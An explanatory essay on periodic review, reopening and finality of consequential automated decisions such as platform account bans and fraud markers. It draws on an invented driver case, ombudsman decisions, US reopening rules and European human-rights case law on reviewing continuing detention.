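# Periodic Review and Revisability of Consequential Automated Decisions

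## Automated decisions and what it means to keep them open

An automated decision is one that software makes, or one in which a person adds little to the software's output. Statutes define the boundary differently. Common examples are a bank's system declining a loan, a benefits agency's system stopping a payment, and an employer's system filtering out a job application that nobody then reads. A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on someone's work, credit, housing, health care, benefits or liberty. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, whether or not it built the software, and the decision subject is the person it decides about.

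Many of these decisions stay in force long after the software makes them, even if the person's circumstances change or the deployer replaces the model. Periodic review means that someone checks at set intervals whether such a decision should still stand. So far, most deployers have left the question of which decisions need review, and how often, to the people affected, who must notice a problem and complain.

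An automated decision can cut off a person's whole income. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically shutting drivers out of its platform. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, states in *Automated decisions* (2026) that drivers were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, with no human involvement. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Uber said it would appeal, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

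### A driver's account

In an invented case, a woman delivers parcels for an app-based platform. In one week of March 2024, three customers in the same block of flats report parcels missing, and the platform refunds them. Every night the platform runs a fraud model on all its drivers. The model uses the refunds, her delivery times and her phone's location to calculate a score of 0.83. The platform has set its threshold at 0.80, so the software closes her account before morning and sends her a standard message.

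The software also enters her name, the word "fraud" and the date in the platform's records. The platform passes this flag to a shared fraud database, which keeps it for six years. In that time, a bank's account-opening system, a car insurer's quotation system and a phone company's credit check each find the flag, and each turns her down or charges her more. None of them receives the score, the threshold or any record of the three refunds. In 2025 the platform retrains its model, and the new version would give the same week's data a score of 0.41. Nobody finds this out, because the nightly run covers only open accounts.

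The model here is the function that turns data into a score, and it is the same for every driver. The decision is what happened to one driver on one night. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write decisions of this type in a compact form that fits her case. Let *y* be the fact the platform cares about but cannot observe, with *y* = 1 if she committed fraud and *y* = 0 if she did not. Let *x̃* be the data the platform holds on her, *p̂*(*x̃*) the model's estimate of the probability of fraud, and *τ* the threshold. Then the decision is

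*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 (close the account) if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 (leave it open) otherwise.

The platform chooses the threshold rather than deriving it from the data. In doing so, it decides how sure it wants to be before closing an account, and therefore how many honest drivers it is prepared to lose.

The formula has no term for the record, which can persist whatever happens to the model or the account. The credit bureau TransUnion keeps fraud indicators on suspected people for up to six years but generally does not retain copies of its scores, so a flag can remain after the score that might have explained it is gone. Retraining the model does not delete the flag, and reopening her account would not by itself clear the entry that the bank reads.

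The invented flag has a close counterpart in Britain. Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members include most banks, credit providers and telecommunication companies, holds entries for up to six years after recording them. It has nearly 800 member organisations, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that these members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, though many of those cases concern identity theft, where the person named may be the victim. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, warns in *Fraud markers* that someone with a mistaken fraud marker may be unable to open a bank account or may have a mortgage application rejected.

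The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168* describes one such mistake. Think Money wrongly recorded a marker for a false application against a customer in 2022 and deleted it only after he complained in August 2025. The ombudsman set his compensation at £250. An old marker can also be correct. In the Service's *DRN-5680178*, a man discovered a 2021 marker after his main bank account was suddenly closed in March 2025. The ombudsman let the marker stand because Virgin Money had received four notifications from other banks that scam victims' money had gone into an account in his name.

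These are banking cases, and people rather than software may have made the filings. The rules also require stronger evidence than the invented platform did. A member's evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, so a score alone would not be enough. Platforms also don't necessarily tell one another about suspected fraud. Uber's *Leading Rideshare Companies Launch Industry Sharing Safety Program in the U.S.* describes the American scheme that Uber and Lyft set up, which covers only the most serious safety incidents, such as sexual assault.

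### One-off and continuing decisions

A refused job application is a one-off decision. Once the employer fills the post, the refusal does nothing further, though the applicant may still feel its effects. A ban on a driver is a continuing decision, because it applies each time the driver tries to log in until someone ends it. A rough test is whether anything would change tomorrow if the deployer cancelled the decision today. The driver could go back to work, but the applicant would gain nothing because someone else has the job.

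A single event can produce both, as in the case described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094320*. In February 2024 Virgin Money declined a landlord's application for a buy-to-let mortgage and, believing that he had altered a bank statement, recorded a marker with Cifas. The refusal ended with that application, but the marker stayed on record. The landlord found out about it after other lenders had turned him down, and in February 2025 he sent the bank an identical copy of the statement. The same check now confirmed that the statement was genuine, and the bank removed the marker that month. It had kept no record of the first check, so it could not establish what had gone wrong.

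### Ways back into a decision

Most institutions have a rule of finality, under which a decision can no longer be challenged once the appeal period ends, so that people can rely on it and disputes end. The ways to revisit a decision despite this rule differ in who has to act and when.

| Route | Who starts it | When | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The decision subject | Within a time limit, usually short | She writes within two weeks to say that the parcels went to a neighbour |
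| Reopening | Either side, depending on the rules | After the decision has become final, on a stated ground such as new evidence or fraud | Two years later the police catch a parcel thief in that block |
| Periodic review | Usually the deployer | At set intervals, for as long as the decision lasts | The platform looks at every closed account once a year |
| Guaranteed re-examination | The deployer, which has no choice about it | At a set time or after a set event, whether or not anyone asks | The platform retrains its model and must rescore everyone whose account the old version closed |

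The last two overlap but are not the same. A yearly review that begins only if the driver sends in a form is periodic but not guaranteed, while a single compulsory check six months after the closure is guaranteed but not periodic.

People with fraud markers must usually start any review themselves. They can find out whether an entry exists by filing a free request with Cifas, which has a month to reply. To dispute the entry, they complain first to the organisation that recorded it, and can then ask Cifas for an independent review. Even a late complaint can succeed on new facts. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276539*, the ombudsman considered whether evidence that had emerged since Barclays filed a marker would make it fair to remove the marker now, but found no such evidence. Several Uber drivers regained their accounts through an informal route in June 2026, after they sought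 help from a television station's investigative team, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026).

### Revisable is not the same as reversible

A decision is revisable if rules and systems allow it to be changed, while its reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo its effects and how difficult that would be. If the platform's terms make every closure final, the driver's ban is not revisable, even though an engineer could restore her account in seconds and she would have lost little in the first week. A mortgage refusal can be revisable but not reversible, as when the bank reconsiders, finds its mistake and approves the loan after the seller has sold the house to someone else.

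The economist Aviel Verbruggen made a similar distinction for public policy in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013). He defined reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how a system functions, and it comes in degrees. It depends on how long the effects last, what revoking the decision costs and whether a substitute will do. For the buyer, a similar house in the next street might be nearly as good, unless the point was to live beside an elderly parent. For the driver, the cost of revoking the decision grows with time, because after three years she has lost three years of earnings and perhaps sold the van.

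Deportation is the starkest example, though people, not software, make those decisions. In 2009 the US government assured the Supreme Court, in *Nken v. Holder*, that people who won their cases after being deported got effective relief "by policy and practice", including help to return. The Court relied on that assurance in reasoning that deportation alone is not an irreparable injury. Three years later the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government before the Court, wrote to the Court to correct it. There had been no established procedure for returns. Officials handled them case by case, people had to arrange their own transport, and some faced significant impediments to getting back. The government still maintained that return could provide effective relief, and the immigration agency had by then issued a directive on how to arrange it.

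A directive did not remove the need for other countries' cooperation in reversing a deportation. In 2026 a federal judge wanted the government to bring back a man it had deported to Mexico despite a court order protecting him. A government lawyer replied that this required separate cooperation from Mexico, which the government had not obtained, the Star-Telegram reported. The same judge noted that two other people in his cases had returned quickly after his orders, so whether a decision can be reversed in practice may vary even under the same rules.

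Compensation rarely makes up for the harm. The landlord with the Virgin Money marker put his losses at about £125,000 and received £250. The Financial Ombudsman Service was not persuaded that the marker had caused the losses, because lenders decline mortgages for many reasons and two had made offers while the marker was in place. That may well be right, but it also means that someone harmed by a marker would have to prove what other lenders would have done without it.

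### Reviewing the system and reviewing the decision

When the driver complains, the platform may answer that it has tested its model and found it 95% accurate, but she is asking whether the decision about her was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the justification for using a model, which concerns its track record across everyone it judges, from the correctness of one decision. Specialists establish the justification by testing and monitoring the model. To contest one decision by a 95% accurate model, a person has to show that they are probably among the 5% it judges wrongly.

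That 5% can be most of the people the model acts against. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and that the model correctly classifies 95% of both the fraudsters and the honest drivers. It flags 950 fraudsters and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest drivers, so about 84% of the closed accounts belong to honest drivers. A review of the system could truthfully report 95% accuracy, even though a review of the individual closures would overturn about five in six.

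Individual decisions can also be correct when the system as a whole is flawed. Suppose a platform looks for fraud only in one poor district and closes only the accounts of real fraudsters there. Every individual review would confirm the closure, and only a review of the whole system would show that people in other districts were escaping scrutiny. A deployer therefore can't substitute one kind of review for the other.

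### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

A person who has lost an account can say that the decision was wrong, or can ask what to change to get a better one. Computer scientists call the first contestability and the second algorithmic recourse. For Huang and Grote, contestability concerns a past decision that someone wants revoked, while recourse concerns a future decision. Their example of recourse is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview. Such advice is based on the assumption that the rejection was correct. If the driver learns that photographing every doorstep would bring her score below 0.80, she has useful recourse, but if she never stole a parcel, she has also been told to correct a fault that was not hers.

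Information that helps a person seek recourse often doesn't help them challenge a decision, and vice versa. For recourse, they need to know about features they can change, such as savings or work experience. A discrimination challenge depends on features like race or age, which the person cannot change and the deployer should not have used. Data errors need a different approach. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its record of her debts is out of date. An explanation of the model might expose the error, but they point out that the bank could find it more reliably by asking her to confirm the record.

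What should suffice to overturn a decision? Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which it can be wrong. It can misjudge the fact, so that *d̂* ≠ *y*: the driver committed no fraud. Or it can misjudge what the evidence warrants, because the data contain errors or the model's estimate is off. They then identify kinds of evidence that should move a deployer by its own standards, and each has a version in her case:

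- Incorrect data. The platform counted another driver's refund against her, and with the right figure her score falls below the threshold.
- Neglected evidence. The building's camera shows a stranger taking the parcels. The model had no input for camera footage, so its score could be reasonable on the data it had and still lead to the wrong result.
- Disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the platform trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only incidental choices such as the random seed, and 60 would close her account while 40 would not. Whichever answer the data really warrant, at least 40 of the models have it wrong. Unless the platform has a reason to trust its chosen model over the rest, a closure on that basis is weak.

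The two papers differ on how willing the deployer will be to listen. Freiesleben and colleagues assume for their analysis that both sides want the correct answer, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. Huang and Grote treat conflict as the normal condition, since a company that helps people find its errors risks liability and loss of trust. Huang and Grote's assumption seems more realistic for a platform with plenty of drivers waiting to join. They also require less evidence to start a review than to win one, and hold that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to start it.

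A continuing decision can be right when the deployer makes it but wrong to maintain later. In 2023 the bank Halifax registered a fraud marker against a young customer, Miss W, over payments into her account. It had asked her twice whether someone had told her to receive them, and she had not answered honestly. She later explained that an acquaintance had pressured her. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6200652*, the ombudsman found no mistake in the original filing but approved of the bank's agreement to remove the marker, given her later explanation and her age at the time. The marker had by then been in place for two years, during which she had trouble obtaining financial services and a home to rent. The bank reconsidered it only when she complained.

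## Why decisions become final and when they can be reopened

Halifax could remove Miss W's marker two years after filing it because no legal rule had made the filing final. Courts and public agencies have less freedom to change their decisions, which usually stand once the time to appeal runs out. The reasons for that rule help show which automated decisions should also be protected from reopening.

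### The case for finality

People make plans around settled decisions. If an agency retroactively cancels a benefit that a family has lived on for three years, the family owes money it has already spent. Under German administrative law, an authority may withdraw an unlawful decision even after the appeal period, but it generally cannot take back money that the recipient has spent in good faith. Someone who lied to get the money loses this protection. The limits don't apply when an authority withdraws an unlawful burden, such as a wrongful ban, because the banned person has not made plans that depend on it. Other people may rely on a burden, though, as a tenant relies on the landlord's refusal of an earlier applicant.

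Disputes also cost money, sometimes more than is at stake. In 2015 a bankruptcy court entered a default judgment (one against a defendant who never answered) against Coney Island Auto Parts over $50,000 in allegedly unpaid invoices. After a marshal seized funds from its bank account in 2021, the company argued that the judgment was void because the other side had not delivered the court papers properly. Three lower courts heard the argument before the U.S. Supreme Court decided it in *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026). The justices held that even a challenge to a void judgment must come within a reasonable time, and the majority found no principle requiring courts to keep their doors "perpetually open" to such claims. The cost of reviewing an automated decision depends on the kind of review. Running the driver's old data through the new model would cost the platform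 almost nothing, while tracking down the building's camera footage would take someone several hours.

When a decision can be challenged endlessly, the advantage goes to whoever can afford to keep challenging it. In 1920 the five leading American meatpackers, accused of monopoly, consented to a court order that also barred them from the grocery trade. Justice Benjamin Cardozo described the challenges that followed in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). A canning cooperative with a contract to sell fruit to one of the packers attacked the order in 1922, two packers attacked it in 1924, and a lower court suspended it from 1925 to 1929. Within a year of its revival, the same two packers asked the court to relax it. Associations of wholesale grocers, whose trade the order protected, had to join the case to oppose them.

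This argument reverses when the stronger party made the decision. A platform with a legal department has little to fear from a long dispute with one driver, and a two-week deadline mainly protects the platform. Finality can still protect the weaker party from an institution that keeps reopening its decisions, such as a benefits agency that revisits ten-year-old awards to reclaim money.

A second decision can also be worse than the first. Suppose an agency has refused 1,000 claims, 900 of them correctly, and hires a reviewer who judges 85% of cases correctly. The reviewer corrects 85 of the 100 wrong refusals but overturns 135 of the correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 150. Reviewing every case reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the original process, usually because the reviewer has more time or better evidence. Some automated decisions are wrong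 so often that even this reviewer would improve on them. In the invented example of the 95% accurate fraud model, about 84% of the closed accounts belonged to honest drivers, and the same reviewer would cut that error rate to 15%.

### Whom a final decision binds

*Res judicata* ("a matter judged") is the rule that a court's final judgment binds the parties. If a driver sues a platform for lost earnings after its model closes her account, and she loses, she cannot bring the same claim next year with a better argument. Another driver whose account the model closed was not a party to her case and can still sue.

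Under a separate doctrine, *functus officio* ("having discharged the office"), an official who has decided a case has no power to decide it again. A licensing officer who refuses a permit on Monday and notices a mistake on Friday may be unable to correct it, even if the applicant agrees that it was a mistake. Countries differ in how strictly they apply the doctrine to public agencies, and many legislatures have replaced it with express powers to reopen decisions.

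Both doctrines allow for the correction of clerical errors. Under Rule 60 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may correct a clerical mistake whenever someone finds one, but other grounds for relief have tighter time limits. Under the current text in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues' *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)* (2026), a party has at most a year to ask for relief because of a mistake, new evidence or an opponent's fraud, and a "reasonable time" for the remaining grounds. The rule does not limit a court's power to set aside a judgment obtained through fraud on the court itself.

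Neither doctrine binds a private platform that closes an account. If the platform tells a driver that the closure is final, that is its own policy, which it can change at any time.

### Finality by degrees

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has one of the clearest graded systems for reopening decisions. Someone who disagrees with its first decision on a retirement or disability insurance claim has 60 days from receiving the notice to ask for reconsideration. After that the decision is binding, but the agency may still reopen it, at the person's request or on its own initiative. The grounds for reopening narrow as time passes, according to the regulations (eCFR, *Subpart J—Determinations, Administrative Review Process, and Reopening of Determinations and Decisions*, as of June 2026).

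| Time since the date of the first notice | Grounds for reopening |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Any reason |
| Up to four years | Good cause: new and material evidence, a clerical error in calculating benefits, or an error that is clear from the evidence the agency considered |
| No limit | Fraud or similar fault, and ten narrower grounds |

Suppose the agency refuses a disability claim in March 2022, and the claimant later finds a hospital letter that nobody had seen. The agency may reopen the case for good cause if she sends the letter in 2024, but 2027 would be too late. If the letter was already in the file and the official plainly misread it, the agency may correct the refusal at any time, because one of the ten further grounds covers obvious errors that went against the claimant. The agency has only four years to correct an obvious error in the claimant's favour.

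A new legal interpretation does not count as good cause by itself. Otherwise one court ruling could reopen years of settled cases at once. A retrained fraud model raises a similar problem because it may simply score the same data differently. The driver's new score of 0.41 would be a much better reason to reopen her case if the platform had retrained the model because it found a fault in the old one.

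The SSA can refuse to reopen a case even within its time windows, and the claimant cannot appeal that refusal. In practice, it usually reopens cases that meet the conditions and time limits, according to *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*, part of SSA's manual for hearings and appeals. For Supplemental Security Income, which goes to people with low incomes, the good-cause window lasts only two years under SSA's *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* (1980). The shorter period gives poor claimants less time to find evidence, but it also gives the agency less time to reopen an award against them.

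One provision treats past and future payments separately. Suppose that, after four years, a pensioner proves that the agency had the wrong birth date and has been paying her too little. The agency will raise her pension from the time it receives the proof, but it will not pay the shortfall for earlier years. If the proof instead shows that the agency has been paying her too much, and no ground for reopening remains, the agency takes no action.

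German law gives the person a stronger claim to a fresh decision. On request, an authority must reconsider a final decision if the facts or the law have since changed in the person's favour, or if new evidence would have led to a better result for them. The Bavarian version, BayVwVfG's *Art. 51 Wiederaufgreifen des Verfahrens*, has the same grounds. The person must apply within three months of learning of the ground, and cannot use one that they failed to raise earlier through gross fault. The authority may also revoke a lawful but burdensome decision for the future on its own initiative, unless it would then have to issue the same decision again. The federal parliament did not change these provisions when it last amended the procedure act, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026).

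### Orders that govern the future

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it can last for decades. When the meatpackers' case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1932, Cardozo distinguished orders that protect rights based on nearly permanent facts from orders that supervise conduct or conditions that change. He called the second kind "provisional and tentative". A court can always adapt such an order, even if the parties agreed to it and the judge never reserved the power to change it.

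The packers still lost. Cardozo asked only whether the danger behind the 1920 order had faded, not whether the order had been right when it was made, because the Court was "not at liberty to reverse under the guise of readjusting". He required the packers to show clearly that new and unforeseen conditions had caused a "grievous wrong". In 1929 Swift and Armour each sold more than $1 billion of goods, while their thirteen chief competitors together sold $407 million. Swift and Armour were still big enough to drive small grocers out of business, so the Court left the order in place.

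Rule 60 now contains the same idea. Under its paragraph (b)(5), a court may release a party from a judgment if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". A change in the law can be enough. A court will lift or modify an injunction if the conduct it forbids becomes legal, as the Seventh Circuit confirmed in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. International Brotherhood, Etc* (1943). A judgment for a debt is different because it only fixes what the debtor already owes, even if he is still paying years later. One trial court used this paragraph to release a man from a judgment of more than $4 million on a loan guarantee, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 1998, in an opinion by Judge Magill.

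Sixty years after the meatpackers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court made some orders easier to change in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with a separate cell for each person awaiting trial. They had expected the number of male prisoners to fall from 245 to 226, but it rose well beyond that, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused because the sheriff had not shown a grievous wrong. The Supreme Court held that this test was too strict for orders that reform public institutions. The party that wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and propose a modification that fits the new circumstances. Inconvenience is not enough, and a party usually cannot rely on a change that it foresaw when it agreed to the order. The justices sent the case back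 for the judge to apply the new test.

In *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, Goldfarb (1997) examined whether the easier test applied outside institutional reform, a question on which lower courts were still divided. Making orders easier to change also has a drawback for the people they protect. A prisoner with a court-ordered right to a single cell, for example, would prefer that order to be final. Kelley argues in *Saving 60(b)(5)* that the Court's later decision in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) made it easier for state and local institutions to escape such orders, and that the power to modify can "safeguard or sabotage" them.

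These rules make finality strongest for findings about the past and weakest for continuing orders, where the arguments for finality apply less. Evidence about a past event usually gets worse as witnesses forget and companies delete data, so a later decision-maker may know less than the first. With a continuing order, new evidence emerges over time about whether it is still needed. A later review also doesn't repeat the old dispute, because nobody in 1920 could have known what the grocery trade would look like in 1930. And lifting an order from today onwards doesn't require anyone to return what they have already received. Human rights courts have used similar reasoning about detention and other continuing measures.

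The power to reopen a decision does not guarantee that anyone will re-examine it. A judge could have relaxed the meatpackers' order at any time after 1920, but considered whether conditions had changed only because two packers petitioned.

### A fraud finding that bars someone indefinitely

The principle is harder to apply when a continuing order rests entirely on a finding about the past. The driver's ban, for example, rests on the platform's finding in March 2024 that she had stolen parcels. Later events cannot change whether she did, so the platform could argue that it has nothing to review.

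The meatpackers made a similar agreement in 1920, when they gave up the grocery trade forever because of alleged past abuses, without admitting any. Cardozo did not re-examine those allegations, but he still asked whether the danger remained. The platform could likewise leave its finding of theft in place and review the ban as a separate decision. Even if the driver did steal the parcels, she may since have worked for another courier for three years without a complaint, or the platform may now require customers to confirm each delivery with a code. Either fact would be relevant to whether the platform still needs to ban her.

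People can disagree about when a danger has passed. Justice Pierce Butler, who dissented in the meatpackers' case, would have let the companies sell groceries wholesale. He pointed out that they now competed with one another, that one had gone bankrupt, and that the government could have the restrictions restored if the old abuses returned. A platform can take that risk more easily, since it can close a reopened account again within minutes.

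When a ban is meant as punishment, the driver's later conduct matters less, and the platform should decide at the start how long the ban ought to last. An indefinite ban for three missing parcels would be hard to defend as punishment.

Separating the ban from the finding does little to help a driver who never stole anything. She cannot show that her conduct has improved, and a reviewer who takes the finding as settled will treat her as a thief who may have reformed. Cardozo could reasonably refuse to look back because the packers were experienced businessmen who had given up the grocery trade "with their eyes open". The driver had no hearing at all, so there is much less reason to treat the untested finding against her as final, and the platform should be willing to examine it properly at least once.

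In the Coney Island case, the justices accepted that a defendant might reasonably wait to challenge a judgment against them until they learned that someone was trying to enforce it. By the same reasoning, any time limit on the driver's challenge to the fraud flag should not start until she learns that the flag exists, which may be when a bank turns her away.

If the platform withdraws its finding, the decisions that rest on it need attention too. The SSA may reopen a case at any time if a court overturns a conviction that made someone lose their benefits, and Rule 60 allows a court to lift a judgment based on an earlier one that has since been reversed. The bank, the insurer and the phone company all acted on the flag against the driver, but no one is obliged to tell them it was wrong.

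## Measures the law requires to be reviewed while they last

The meatpackers' order could have stayed in force indefinitely if nobody had petitioned against it. But for some continuing measures, above all those that take away a person's liberty, courts require the government to provide a way to review the measure later. Without one, the measure can be unlawful even if it was justified when imposed. People rather than software make nearly all of these decisions, but they are continuing decisions, like the driver's ban.

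### Grounds that can change

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people only for listed reasons, such as a criminal conviction, reasonable suspicion of an offence, mental disorder or pending deportation. Under its fourth paragraph, anyone in detention can ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful and to order release if it is not. The *Guide on Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), written by staff of the European Court of Human Rights, summarises the case law but does not bind the Court's judges.

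A fixed prison sentence normally needs no further review. If a court imprisons a man for five years for a robbery, its judgment already contains the check that Article 5 requires, and the fact that he committed the robbery will not change. A hospital, however, may hold a psychiatric patient only while her disorder is serious enough to justify it, and she may recover. When the grounds for detention can change with time, the person must be able to go back to a court or a similarly independent body. The same applies to a suspect whom a court keeps in custody because his alleged crime caused public unrest, since that reason lasts only as long as his release would actually disturb public order.

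A person can be entitled to a review even when it cannot lead to release. In an Austrian case, a man was serving a prison sentence while also under an order detaining him in a mental institution. The Court held that he was entitled to a review of the order, even though lifting it would only have moved him to an ordinary prison. Similarly, a platform might close a driver's account for both fraud and low ratings. Clearing her of fraud would not reopen the account, but it would remove the reason for the fraud flag that her bank sees.

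### Who has to start the review

When police arrest someone on suspicion of a crime, they must bring the suspect before a judge promptly, whether or not the suspect asks. A delay of more than four days is too long on its face. If this first check depended on an application, it would miss some of the people most likely to need it. The European Court of Human Rights reasons that the check should be automatic because detainees whom officers have mistreated, or who are mentally frail or don't speak the judge's language, may be unable to apply.

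After that first appearance, it is mostly up to the detainee to seek review. Article 5 gives detainees a right to bring proceedings, but it does not oblige states to hold automatic periodic reviews. States that choose to hold them must do so at reasonable intervals and without discrimination. States also can't easily stop detainees from asking again. In a Bulgarian case, the Court found a two-month ban on new requests for release unjustified, though it might accept a ban on someone who was plainly abusing the procedure.

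For psychiatric patients in long-term confinement, the Court has also rejected the opposite arrangement, in which only the authorities can start a review. Automatic review protects patients who cannot ask for one, but a patient may still need to apply if the institution reviews the case too late or not at all. Without a right to apply, a patient who recovers in February could be held for another eleven months in a hospital that reviews every patient each January.

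In *M.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that a right to apply for review is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it. M.H., a woman with Down's syndrome, lived with her mother until January 2003, when a social worker with a warrant removed her from the house. A hospital then detained her for up to 28 days for assessment. Patients had 14 days to apply to a tribunal for discharge, but M.H. lacked the legal capacity to instruct a solicitor. Her mother used a statutory power to order her discharge, but a doctor blocked the order by certifying that M.H. would probably be a danger to herself or others.

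The day before the 28 days ended, the local council applied to a court to remove the mother's legal status as nearest relative. The application automatically extended the detention, and M.H. now had no way to apply to the tribunal. Her solicitors instead asked a government minister to refer the case. The tribunal met on 26 March, almost eight weeks after the social worker had taken her from home, and refused to discharge her. She left in July, when the council found her a suitable place to live.

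The Court found a breach for the first 27 days only. A patient with legal capacity could have challenged the detention in that time, and the state had to put M.H. as nearly as possible in the same position. It could have done so through automatic review, for example, or by authorising or requiring someone else to act for her. The tribunal's eventual decision against releasing her made no difference, because the breach was that she had had no usable way to reach it.

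The judges accepted the later procedure because the minister, once asked, had a legal duty to refer her case. They distinguished an earlier Russian case in which only medical staff could apply to a court, so that access to a judge depended on the "good will of the detaining authority". They acknowledged that a patient without a willing relative might have had nobody to make the request, but they declined to decide a case that was not before them. That leaves a gap in the safeguards for the same people the automatic check after arrest is meant to protect.

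The UK government had argued that automatic reviews would overload the tribunals and take doctors away from patients. It also objected to automatically reviewing only patients who lack capacity, because someone would have to sort the patients first, and a patient whom the hospital wrongly classed as capable could not challenge that mistake either. This is a good objection to sorting, but it can also be read as a reason to review everyone automatically.

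Two United Nations treaties make the state responsible for review from the start. Article 12(4) of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires measures that affect a person's legal capacity, such as the appointment of a guardian to manage their money, to last for the shortest time possible and be reviewed regularly by an independent and impartial authority or court. Article 25 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children whom the authorities have placed in care or treatment a right to periodic review of their treatment and every other circumstance relevant to the placement. The review should therefore reveal whether a foster home has become unsuitable, even if the original reason for removing the child still holds. Neither article sets an interval for review or requires the person affected, who may be unable to write an application, to apply for one.

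### What the reviewer must be able to do

A scheduled review can be useless if it relies on old evidence, because a reviewer who rereads a three-year-old file will usually reach the same decision again. The European Court of Human Rights requires a court reviewing a psychiatric detention to consider the patient's current health and dangerousness, using up-to-date medical assessments, rather than the events that led to the original order.

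The person also needs enough information to contest the measure. Police must tell an arrested person the essential legal and factual reasons for the arrest in simple language. The authorities cannot withhold documents that a detainee needs to challenge the detention. The reviewing court need not answer every argument, but it cannot ignore concrete facts that cast doubt on the detention, and repeated stock replies may breach Article 5. A patient who submits a new psychiatric report and receives the same paragraph as last year has in effect had no review.

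The reviewing body must be independent of both the government and the parties, and must be able to order release, not just recommend it. In a 2021 Belgian case, the Court accepted that conditions on release can cause a similar problem. A mandatory trial period before discharge could in principle keep a patient confined after the legal grounds for confinement have gone.

How quickly the court must decide depends on the circumstances. The Court has found 17 days and 26 days excessive in separate cases, but it tolerated 14 to 16 months before Turkey's Constitutional Court in complex cases arising from a state of emergency. The reviewing court must hear a detainee, in person or through a representative, at reasonable intervals, but it need not hold a hearing on every application. In a Swiss case, the Court accepted a review without a new hearing because the man had offered no relevant information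 about his personality since the last hearing.

### Sentences meant to last for life

Review is harder to justify for life imprisonment, because the sentence punishes a crime that no later event can undo. In England, some murderers receive a whole life order, under which they stay in prison until they die unless a minister releases them on compassionate grounds. The published policy limited such release to prisoners who were dying or severely incapacitated. An earlier system included a ministerial review after 25 years, but the 2003 law that replaced it did not.

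In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), three prisoners challenged their whole life orders. The European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that the orders breached Article 3 of the Convention, which prohibits inhuman or degrading punishment, because the law offered the prisoners no real prospect of release and no proper review. The judges did not object to life sentences, or to keeping a prisoner until death because he remained dangerous. The ruling did not give the three men any prospect of imminent release.

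The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that imprisonment can serve to punish, deter, protect the public and rehabilitate, that the balance between these purposes may shift over a long sentence, and that only a review can show whether it has. Without a review, nothing the prisoner does can affect his punishment, which lasts longer the longer he lives. If a man of 25 and a man of 65 commit a murder together, the younger might serve sixty years and the older twenty.

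The Court left the form and timing of the review to each state, though it noted clear support in international and comparative law for a first review within 25 years and periodic reviews after that. But it held that a prisoner is entitled to know from the outset what he must do to be considered for release, and when a review will take place or he may seek one. It would be "capricious", it said, to expect him to work towards rehabilitation without knowing whether anyone would ever take it into account. A life sentence without any provision for review therefore breaches Article 3 on the day of sentencing, even if a review might not be due for decades.

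The UK government said it had dropped the 25-year review because the new law moved decisions about these sentences from ministers to independent judges. The Court replied that deciding well at the start is separate from checking later whether the sentence is still justified. Similarly, a platform that replaces a crude fraud model with an excellent one will wrongly close fewer accounts, but it won't learn from the new model whether a closure is still needed three years later.

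In *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Villiger*, Villiger (2013), the only dissenter, agreed that sentences without review raise serious problems but thought the majority had examined them at the wrong moment. Under the Court's case law, whether treatment is inhuman or degrading depends on how severe it is for a particular person in particular circumstances. The majority had judged the sentence in the abstract, by looking decades ahead. Villiger would have assessed each man's present situation. One had served just over five years and another nearly 17, so he found no breach for either. The third, after nearly 27 years, was approaching the borderline, but English courts had found in 2008 and 2009 that punishment and deterrence still justified his detention.

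Villiger's approach has the advantage of requiring an actual injustice before a court condemns a sentence, but someone has to discover that injustice. A prisoner would have to guess when his detention had stopped being justified and then take his case through the courts, having had no reason until then to record his progress. The majority's rule requires a way to detect when detention stops being justified to be in place before anyone knows whether that will happen, which seems better for a measure that may last fifty years.

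The European Court of Human Rights later accepted a system with no fixed review date. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the minister's power of release was wider than the published policy suggested. The minister had to consider all exceptional circumstances, including exceptional progress in prison, and give reasons that a court could examine. In *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), the European Court found that this ruling had remedied the breach. The applicant had no scheduled review but could ask for one at any time.

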